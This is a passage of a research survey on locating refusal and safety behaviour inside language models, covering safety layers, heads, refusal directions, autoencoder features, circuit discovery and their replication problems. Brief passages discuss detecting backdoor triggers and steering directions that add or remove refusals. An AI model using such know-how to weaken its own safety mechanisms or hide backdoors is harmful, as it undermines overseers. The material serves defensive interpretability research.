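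The same irregularity appears inside the leading block. In the Qwen pair, layer 8 alone restored 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three prompt sets, while layers 8 and 9 together restored only 2, 3 and 2. Zong and colleagues single out layer 8 as the most important, but it again restored just one more refusal than the next layer each time.

The order in which the search added blocks also depended on the prompts. For the Qwen pair, layers 0 to 3 were added last on TwinPrompt, fifth on SGXSTest and fourth on AdvBench. The researchers report that orders derived from AdvBench tended to cause more refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts than those derived from SGXSTest, though many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs of the same model.

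With only seven blocks, researchers could test all 128 combinations, compared with 28 transplants in a greedy search. They could then report each block's average contribution over all possible orders of transplanting the blocks, known as its Shapley value, and how widely that contribution varies. The range matters as much as the average, because a block that adds five refusals in some combinations and removes five in others would have an average near zero.

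### Earlier claims about safety layers and safety heads

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea that safety belongs to a few middle layers. The researchers measured how similar a model's activations were within pairs of ordinary questions and within pairs of one ordinary and one harmful question. The two kinds of pair were equally similar in the first layers. A gap opened in the middle layers and later levelled off. To look for exact boundaries, the researchers scaled the weights in a range of layers and counted how often the model refused harmless requests. Baek, in a presentation of the paper, gives the ranges as layers 6 to 14 for Llama 2 7B, 6 to 12 for Llama 3 8B, 6 to 11 for Gemma 2B and 11 to 15 for Phi-3-mini.

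Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated both steps on the same four models. The gap opened in nearly the same place with all ten sets of harmful questions. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) also reports this gap. The boundaries did not replicate. With three sets of harmless requests, the upper boundary could have been layer 16, 20, 24 or 29 for Llama 2, and layer 13, 16 or 28 for Llama 3. The original code was not available, so Li, Su and colleagues wrote their own test for refusals, and its results agreed closely with a human's judgements.

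The replicated result is only predictive. It shows where harmful and ordinary questions become easier to tell apart. A useful null model would replace the harmful questions with another distinctive group, such as medical questions. If the same gap between that group and ordinary questions appeared in the same layers, calling them "safety layers" would be misleading.

To find safety heads, Zhou and colleagues tested each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat separately and found that only a few noticeably affected refusal. The top heads overlapped considerably with those of Vicuna, another model built on the same base, which suggests that they formed before safety training. However, two ways of ablating a head gave almost entirely different top tens in the same model, so a list of the most important heads has a definite meaning only when researchers specify the intervention.

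Claims about which layers matter also depend on the measure. Weng and colleagues found that the final quarter of the network supplied a median of 64% of the MLPs' push towards refusal after post-training, up from 23% before. This measure, like Liu and colleagues' neuron score, counts only direct effects on the next word, so it favours late layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) also places most safety signals in late layers, but in Llama the signal for harmful prompts peaked at layer 19 in English and layer 27 in Vietnamese.

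Shifting a range of layers slightly can change how well an intervention works. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compares the same intervention on layers 12 to 22 and on layers 14 to 24. The earlier range scored higher on every measure, although the two share nine of their eleven layers. The comparison helps in choosing where to intervene, but it does not show that all eleven layers in the earlier range take part in refusal.

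### What a layer contains

Pan and colleagues, who developed NeuronTune, argue that a layer is too coarse a unit because it contains both neurons for safety and neurons for ordinary usefulness. They support this with results from DINM, an existing method that edits one layer to make a model refuse more harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B as they varied the share of the layer's weights that DINM updated. The unedited model refused so few harmful requests because they came with adversarial prompts.

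| Share of weights updated | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Exam questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 2% | 64% |
| 5% | 43% | 4% | 62% |
| 10% | 82% | 42% | 60% |
| 20% | 99% | 86% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |

Editing the whole layer destroys the model's usefulness. But updating fewer weights is also a weaker edit, so the table doesn't show that choosing the right neurons would avoid the damage. On this model, NeuronTune refused 50% of harmful and 3% of harmless requests, similar to the 5% edit. NeuronTune's advantage is much clearer on Llama 2 7B, where both methods refused about 91% of harmful requests, but NeuronTune refused 1% of harmless ones, compared with 41% for DINM.

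Compared with brain imaging, studying layers and heads requires few tests, and researchers can repeat them as often as they like. Most of the uncertainty about layers 8 to 11 comes from a lack of repetition, although Zong and colleagues checked every answer by hand, which makes repeating the tests slower.

Coarse units do not automatically give more repeatable locations, however. Li, Su and colleagues could not calculate an overlap for safety layers because they could not find the layers' boundaries. For the safety neurons of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, they found that the neurons selected with all ten sets of harmful prompts made up 48 to 62% of those selected with at least one set, depending on the model. This share fell to between 14 and 19% after they removed neurons that were also selected with ordinary prompts, so many of the consistently selected neurons were not specific to safety.

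A positive result for a block shows only that something inside it matters, just as a significant cluster in a brain scan shows only that there is activity somewhere in the cluster. That leaves many candidates, since a block of four MLP layers in Llama-3.1-8B contains 57,344 neurons.

Screening layers first and then searching for neurons only in the best ones works if the important layers each have an effect alone. In the Llama pair, a threshold of three restored refusals would have excluded every block, although the blocks together restored 21. A safer screen would also remove each block from the full transplant to find those that matter only in combination.

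## Directions and learned features as the unit

A network's designers divide it into neurons, heads and layers before training. A behaviour may not follow those divisions, so researchers also look for it in directions and learned features.

### Why a behaviour may match no single neuron

A layer can store more concepts than it has neurons, as long as few of the concepts are present at once. Researchers call this superposition. For example, two neurons can store three concepts. Concept A produces the activations (1, 0), B produces (−0.5, 0.87) and C produces (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them, so both are polysemantic.

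Each concept can still be read along its own direction. If only A is present, the score along A's direction is 1, and the scores along the other two are −0.5. If A and B are both present, each scores 0.5 and C scores −1. But if all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as when none are present.

Larger layers have room for many more directions. A residual stream with 4,096 entries has only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.016, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The stream can therefore hold far more than 4,096 directions that barely interfere with each other.

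A direction can also separate two classes better than any of the neurons it combines. Suppose neuron 1 responds to harmful requests and to any mention of chemistry, while neuron 2 responds only to chemistry. Within each class of prompts, both activations have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Harmful prompts raise neuron 1's activation by an average of 1 and leave neuron 2's unchanged. The last column assumes normally distributed activations.

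| Unit | Difference between averages | Standard deviation | Cohen's d | Harmful prompt scores higher than harmless one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Neuron 1 − 0.8 × neuron 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 88% |

Subtracting neuron 2 removes most of the variation due to chemistry. A search that tests neurons one by one would discard neuron 2, because it carries no information about harmfulness on its own.

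### The difference between class averages

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. If h(p) is the activation on prompt p, and the two sets contain n₁ and n₂ prompts, the difference-in-means direction is

v = (1/n₁)·Σ h(p) over set 1 − (1/n₂)·Σ h(p) over set 2

In the two-neuron example, v is (1, 0), which is just neuron 1. The best direction is 39 degrees away from v because it also accounts for the noise the neurons share. Unlike a difference between averages, a linear probe can learn this correction.

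The gap can be larger in a real model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions and compared its average final-layer activations before 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers. The difference between the two averages pointed 63 degrees away from the direction a probe learned. Activations for wrong answers varied widely along this difference direction, so it separated individual refusals from wrong answers less cleanly than the probe's direction did.

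A fitted direction needs testing on new prompts even more than a single neuron does. Suppose the stream's 4,096 entries contained only independent noise, and a team averaged 200 prompts in each set. Chance differences across the entries would add up, so v would separate those prompts with a d of about 6.4, but d would be about zero on new prompts. Real activations vary mainly along fewer dimensions, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

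### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation h from a long list z of feature activations, most of them zero. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the quantity that training minimises as

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·R(z), with z = σ(W·h + b) and ĥ = D·z + c

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and R(z) penalises activity in the list, for example by adding up its entries. Each column of D is the direction of one learned feature. The function σ sets many entries to zero. In the common TopK design, σ keeps only the k largest entries, so the penalty is unnecessary.

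The objective for a transcoder is nearly the same, except that z comes from the MLP's input x, and ŷ is an estimate of the MLP's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + α·R(z)

Each of its features therefore has an input direction, which determines when it activates, and an output direction, which it adds to the result.

Neither objective is specific to a particular behaviour, so a team can train the dictionary once and then search it for refusal, backdoors or anything else, including behaviours nobody anticipated. Testing more units raises the threshold for statistical significance only slightly. With 131,072 features for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a Bonferroni correction requires a t of about 5.7, compared with 5.3 for neurons. The greater risk is that training can produce features that reconstruct activations well but that the model doesn't use.

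### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about a variable the model computes, and uses interventions to learn where the model stores it. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025) gives the carried digit in addition as one example. If researchers run the model on 17 + 25, which carries a 1, but replace the carried digit with the 0 from 30 + 47, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

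DAS looks for a small subspace, a set of directions and all their combinations, in which this replacement works. Let P be the projection onto the subspace, and let h_b and h_c be the activations on a base input b and a second input c. Training chooses P to maximise

F(P) = share of pairs (b, c) for which M(b; h_b + P(h_c − h_b)) = y(b, c)

Here M is the model's answer after the replacement and y is the answer the hypothesis predicts. Everything outside the subspace keeps its value from the base input.

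The method therefore selects for causal effect from the start, unlike a difference between averages or a sparse autoencoder. But researchers must specify the variable and the expected answer for every pair. They could do this for a backdoor whose trigger they know, but not for one they haven't discovered.

### Which unit located variables best

*MIB* compares several units on variables like the carried digit. Only DAS learns its directions for the variable being tested. For the other units, the researchers trained a mask on the same kind of pairs to choose which ones to replace. *MIB* counts any entry of a hidden vector as a neuron, so the "neurons" in the table are mostly entries of the residual stream. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. The table gives the percentage of replacements in Llama-3.1-8B that produced the predicted answer, averaged over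 layers.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiple choice: answer | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
| Simple multiple choice: position of answer | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| School science: answer | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| School science: position of answer | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Addition: carried digit | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
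| City: continent | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| City: country | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| City: language | 63 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 47 |

DAS had the highest score for every variable, which is unsurprising because it was the only method that built its units for the task. *MIB* treats its score as a target for other methods. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer, because both went through the same selection. Autoencoder features scored lower than neurons in every row and in the averages for Gemma 2 2B, where the gap was sometimes only one point. *MIB* used publicly available autoencoders, so better ones might narrow the gap.

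Averaging over layers favours methods that work at many depths, which matters less to a team that needs only one location. In the best layer, every method scored at least 99% on locating the answer to simple multiple-choice questions. DAS still scored 3 to 6 points higher than neurons on facts about cities. No method convincingly located the carried digit, and the scores for Gemma 2 were at chance. These models may not use a carried digit, or they may store it in a form that no linear subspace captures.

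Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report later results from an open competition on the benchmark. One team added non-linear functions to DAS. On Llama-3.1-8B, the team's simpler version raised the scores for continent, country and language by 9 to 12 points, to 84, 70 and 72, but didn't improve on DAS for the carried digit.

Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough transformation can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't contain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists such searches among the methods that can produce explanations for random networks. The higher scores would be more convincing if the same search failed on a randomised copy of the model. None of the benchmark's tasks involves a safety behaviour, so the ranking of units may differ for refusal or backdoors.

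### Is refusal one direction?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several such directions, and also cones of them. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basis directions with no negative weights.

A single mechanism can account for several directions that each change the behaviour. Suppose the later layers respond to only one direction. Five perpendicular directions can each lie at 63 degrees to it, so pushing the activation along any of them also moves it 45% as far along the direction that matters. The mechanism would then look like a five-dimensional cone. Wollschläger and colleagues caution that perpendicular directions need not be independent, so they applied a stricter test, in which intervening on one direction must leave the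 other unaffected. They still found more than one direction.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks the model can't perform. In Gemma 2 9B, cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing details. Similarly, many kinds of refusal shared a core set of autoencoder features, while other features were specific to one kind.

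The cosines alone are weak evidence of a shared component. Ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting averages taken from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for the ten sets of refused prompts and the harmless set were all equally far apart, every pair of those directions would have a cosine of exactly 0.5, even if the refusals had nothing in common. The interventions are better evidence, because a difference in topic alone wouldn't explain why every direction produces refusals.

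Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many dimensions are enough to control refusal reliably. For refusals that come from safety training, one was enough in both models they tested, and adding more helped little. Several different directions worked about equally well. For refusals of harmless requests caused by an instruction to refuse everything, even five dimensions were not enough.

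However, the two sets of directions in this comparison differ in more than the kind of refusal. Wang and colleagues derived the safety directions from activations at the end of a prompt and the general ones from activations at the end of a finished reply, so some of the extra complexity may come from the varied wording of the replies.

Kazei studied another kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer because it doesn't know the answer. Three directions, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, each turned most of Qwen3-1.7B's invented answers into replies that began like refusals, but only about a third became complete refusals. Making the model start with the same opening words, without changing any activation, produced the same share of complete refusals. These directions therefore seem to control how a reply begins, much like the neurons in Qwen3-4B that affected the wording of a refusal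 more than the decision to refuse.

Together, these studies support the claim that one direction can be enough to control refusals that come from safety training. Other directions also work, so the studies don't justify calling any one of them *the* refusal direction. They also don't show that one direction controls every kind of refusal.

### Plausible features in random networks

Researchers often judge learned features by whether they have a clear meaning. To automate this, they ask a language model to describe a feature from texts that activate it, then test whether the description helps a model recognise where else the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models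 with random weights.

In many settings, especially for the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained ones. In a control that gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared, scores fell to near chance. This suggests that much of the score comes from the words themselves, which an autoencoder can still pick out after random layers, as the probes on the untrained BERT did.

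However, features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A feature that activates on the word "bomb" could therefore appear in a network that has learned nothing, so one that activates on dangerous requests in many different wordings would be better evidence of learning.

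### Features that change with the training seed

A model has a fixed set of neurons, but each training run of an autoencoder produces its own set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders varied more between runs than an older design with a sparsity penalty.

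Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often individual features reappear across training runs, using 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never, and the second group was smaller. The 75% average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, possibly because the model was smaller and the dictionary had only 16,384 features.

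The stable features also mattered more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Removing them did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable features. The researchers removed more unstable features because these were active less than half as often. Unstable features responded more often to surface details. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

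The unstable features changed from run to run but covered much the same subspace. Two autoencoders can divide one subspace along different axes, so a behaviour might have a reproducible location in a subspace but not in any single feature. This subspace is a poor location, however, because its effective size is about 60% of the residual stream's dimensions. A team that wants to name a single feature should first check that it appears in several training runs.

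### Learned features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski showed in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) that many transcoder features are close copies of the neurons that researchers had hoped to replace. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and called a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both matched those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7. They counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

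In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up from 6% of the dictionary in the 1-billion-parameter model to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter model. They were active much more often than other features, so they accounted for 58 to 83% of all feature activations. Early layers contained far fewer of them.

Neuron features were also more reproducible. Of about 32,000 features in the smallest transcoder trained for the seed test, 9,800 reappeared when it was retrained with a new seed, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In a transcoder with a million features, 22,000 reappeared, of which 10,500 were neuron features. Making the dictionary about thirty times larger only roughly doubled the number of stable features. However, more than half of the stable features in the larger transcoder were not copies of neurons, so transcoders also learn some stable structure beyond individual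 neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. Agreement was about 0.3, where 1 means identical. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The comparison covered only small changes, so it doesn't rule out a role for the other features under larger interventions. There is also causal evidence for some neuron features, since ablating those involved in addition cut accuracy from 94% to 31%.

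### What learned features still add

A feature that nearly copies a neuron may still be easier to interpret than the neuron if it is inactive for many of the neuron's weaker activations. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but harder to interpret across their full range.

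Transcoders also represent specific concepts that no single neuron isolates. Researchers tested 1,500 two-word phrases, looking for units that respond to each one. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 76% of cases, compared with close to 0% for neurons. In another example, Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons to translate the Russian word for "red". The transcoder had features specific to "red", each a mixture of two to four neurons.

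The strongest practical argument for learned features is that they can give more compact circuits. With about 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders accounted for more of the model's computation than the same number of neurons, although TopK transcoders didn't. The advantage also depends on how researchers score each unit's importance. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoder features gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons with an older scoring method, but that the difference disappeared with a newer one.

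Which unit does better also depends on the measure. Transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately than a small set of neurons with a trained linear correction, but the corrected neurons better preserved the model's next-token predictions. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore have little influence on behaviour.

A backdoor trigger made of a few fixed words resembles the two-word phrases, so a learned feature may isolate it even when no neuron does. But the trigger must appear often enough in the dictionary's training data for the dictionary to learn it. Antoun and colleagues supplied extra examples for Gaperon-8B, which a team that doesn't know the trigger can't do.

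## Circuits and groups of neurons as the unit

A behaviour may depend on several parts of a network working together. Researchers who look for a circuit try to identify those parts and the connections between them. A description of a circuit is more detailed than a list of neurons or features, but there are far more possible circuits to choose from.

### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers first represent the model as a graph. Its nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects each node to every later node that receives its output. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can change what one head contributes to one later MLP without changing its other contributions.

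The search also needs pairs of prompts. In a common test task, greater-than, the clean prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which the model should continue with a number above 73. The corrupt prompt replaces 1973 with 1901, so almost any number fits. To score a connection, researchers run the model on the clean prompt, give that one connection its value from the corrupt run, and measure how much the behaviour M changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, estimate that this takes two runs per connection for each prompt. For the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, that is about 65 million runs.

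Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once from the slope of M:

score ≈ (corrupt activation − clean activation) × slope of M at the clean activation

This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose M rises from 0 to 1 as an activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 as the activation rises to its clean value of 10. The slope at 10 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero, even though changing the activation to its corrupt value of 0 would remove the whole effect. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the slope at several points between the corrupt and clean runs. The average here is 0.1, and multiplying it by the change of 10 gives the correct effect size of 1.

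EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, even if the activation moves much further in some steps than in others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) corrects this with CEAP, which weights each slope by how far the activation moves in that step.

Researchers then choose a cut-off, keep perhaps the 200 connections with the largest absolute scores, and drop any that lead nowhere. To test the result, they run the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and again with only the circuit ablated. Arora and colleagues define two measures, where m is the model's preference for the right answer:

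faithfulness = (m of circuit alone − m with all ablated) / (m of full model − m with all ablated)

completeness = (m without circuit − m with all ablated) / (m of full model − m with all ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, so it is sufficient for the behaviour, and a completeness of 0, so it is also necessary. If the behaviour metric m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 for the circuit alone and 1.8 for the model without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.2. The circuit reproduces 90% of the behaviour, but 20% remains without it.

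These ratios become unstable when the model shows almost no effect on a prompt. Wu and colleagues describe one prompt on which a circuit of 31 connections missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80. They attribute such extreme values to a denominator close to zero, not to a large difference in behaviour between the circuit and the model. Averaging m over all prompts before dividing, as Arora and colleagues do, reduces the problem.

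### Why a circuit is harder to test than a neuron

A network with 100 connections has about 17 trillion possible circuits of ten connections. Doubling the network to 200 connections multiplies that figure by about 1,300. GPT-2 small has roughly 10⁵²⁷ possible circuits of 200 connections, far too many to test or correct for one by one.

A test of a single neuron has a clear null hypothesis, that the neuron has no effect, and researchers can correct for the number of neurons tested. A discovered circuit is the product of a search, so researchers have to measure its faithfulness on new prompts. Even high faithfulness on new prompts doesn't show whether a different circuit would do equally well, or whether every connection in this one is needed.

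The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which also compares units for locating single variables, has a separate track for circuits. It measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, so a method's score does not depend on a single cut-off. In the original comparison, gradient-based scores such as EAP-IG and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. Arora and colleagues report that RelP, a newer gradient-based method, now ranks highest. A highly ranked method finds faithful circuits, but it may not find the same circuit again.

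### Strict tests of six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six well-known circuits against three strict standards. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on half of the prompts, give or take ten percentage points. For independence, the model's performance with the circuit removed should be unrelated to the full model's performance. For minimality, every connection in the original circuit should matter more than most connections on random paths that the researchers added to it.

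| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into artificial models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Identifying who receives something | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the two above them come from much smaller models. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the circuit for identifying a recipient, without making either circuit less faithful.

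All four discovered circuits were still far better than chance. The two in GPT-2 small were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any one of the four also did more damage than removing random connections outside it.

A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test found no difference, so a test with few prompts is easier to pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference, so the failures are stronger evidence than the passes.

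### Do searches find the same circuit again?

Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts for each of three language tasks, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. The researchers tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which corresponds to sharing 89%.

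Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. At those levels, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5% of its value with exact scores and 10% or more with EAP. The effects of connections near the cut-off can easily differ by less than that, so a new sample of prompts will move some of them in or out of the circuit.

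Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. For the greater-than task in the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, yet they gave a different answer from the full model on similar shares of prompts, 19% and 20%. For the task of identifying a recipient, two circuits shared a single connection, but both gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability is less surprising because they explain so little of the model's behaviour.

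Better scoring can make circuits depend less on the choice of prompts. Wu and colleagues compared circuits from four separate sets of 1,000 prompts, and the circuits CEAP found overlapped at least as much as those EAP-IG found. More data also helps. *Seeing Through Circuits*, a 2026 paper on image transformers, reports that circuits become steadily more stable as the number of images grows.

Neither remedy addresses the fact that circuits can vary with the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The prompts followed several sentence templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

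Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, found a circuit overlap of 0.80 after rewording the prompts. They averaged their circuits over a set of prompts, while Wu and colleagues identified circuits for single prompts. An averaged circuit can be repeatable even if no single prompt uses all of it. Harmful requests can take many forms, so a refusal circuit found with one template may not generalize well to requests with another structure.

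Wu and colleagues also tested models trained to use few weights, hoping this would force different templates to share one circuit. The overlap between templates rose, but for one task the overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

A circuit can also change while the direction built from it stays nearly the same. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looked for circuits behind toxicity and sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B, using two different samples of examples. The overlap between the connections found from each sample was 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the directions built from the circuits had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Averaging over many features makes the direction insensitive to which connections the search selects. For these two behaviours, the direction was therefore more repeatable than the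 circuit it came from.

However, different circuits are not always functionally equivalent. Mahale compared circuits found in GPT-2 small under different settings and describes them as functionally uncorrelated. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.015.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even checking every possible circuit can turn up several that reproduce a network's outputs perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has 18 connections and so at most 262,144 circuits, few enough to check them all. Of these, 85 reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. Each of the 85 had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logical operations.

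As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of circuits, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of the 85 circuits may just be others with a few harmless connections added, so there may be fewer than 85 separate routes. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that toy networks may differ from language models. But the result shows that perfect faithfulness alone can't identify a unique location, which is an example of the identifiability problem.

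One reason is redundancy. A behaviour may have several routes that are each sufficient to produce it, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination. If one route is removed, others can compensate, which some researchers call the hydra effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a theoretical result that ordinary training on hierarchically structured data tends to spread predictive power over several components, so that others can make up for the loss of one.

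To find redundant parts by removal, researchers must remove them together, but the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. Testing for sufficiency often takes less compute. If researchers ablate everything except one candidate route and the behaviour persists, that route is sufficient, even if removing it from the intact model would have no effect.

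### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues compared circuits of neurons with circuits of autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to make a verb agree with its subject in four kinds of sentence, such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and another 40 to test it.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look inefficient because they counted the entries of an MLP's output as neurons. Counting the hidden activations instead gave circuits about a hundred times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden activation separately, which makes training more likely to align useful features with single neurons. The MLP applies no such function to the entries of its output, so features are not especially likely to align with them.

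RelP, a newer scoring method, closed the remaining gap. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current prompt, then computes the slope in one backward pass. Integrated gradients, the method it replaced, needed ten passes in this study. With RelP, about 200 nodes gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

These 200 nodes may be fewer than 200 different neurons, because the study counts the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. The comparison also favours autoencoders in one respect, because a circuit of features may include the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which has no interpretation.

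The result removes one argument for training an autoencoder first, at least for this kind of task. But it comes from only four sentence templates, and the findings of Wu and colleagues suggest that other templates might involve different neurons.

### Finding groups of neurons without choosing a behaviour

The methods described so far start from a behaviour that researchers have chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead start from ten million ordinary prompts and look for neurons that are repeatedly important together. These groups, which they call communities, are the closest counterpart to clusters in a brain scan, but they are defined by shared importance rather than physical contact.

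For each prompt, the researchers score every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B at the last token:

importance = |activation × slope of the log probability of the predicted token|

For each prompt, the method takes the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. It links two neurons if both are selected for the same prompts. Neurons that are important on many prompts will often coincide by chance, so the weight of each link is a z-score that compares the number of shared prompts with the number expected from how often each neuron is selected. A link needs at least five shared prompts and a z-score of at least 8.

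As with t values, a high z need not mean a strong association. Two neurons that are each important on 3,500 of the ten million prompts should share about 1.2 prompts by chance. If they share 40, 33 times as many, z is about 35. Two neurons that are each important on a million prompts reach the same z by sharing 110,000, only 10% more than chance. The researchers limit this problem by removing 17 "always on" neurons, which appear on the list for more than 20% of prompts.

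The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into groups. Its resolution setting works like the cluster-forming threshold, in that a higher value gives smaller groups with stronger links. No single value suits every behaviour, so Shilov and colleagues use six settings from 32 to 1,024 and pool the resulting groups that have at most 128 neurons.

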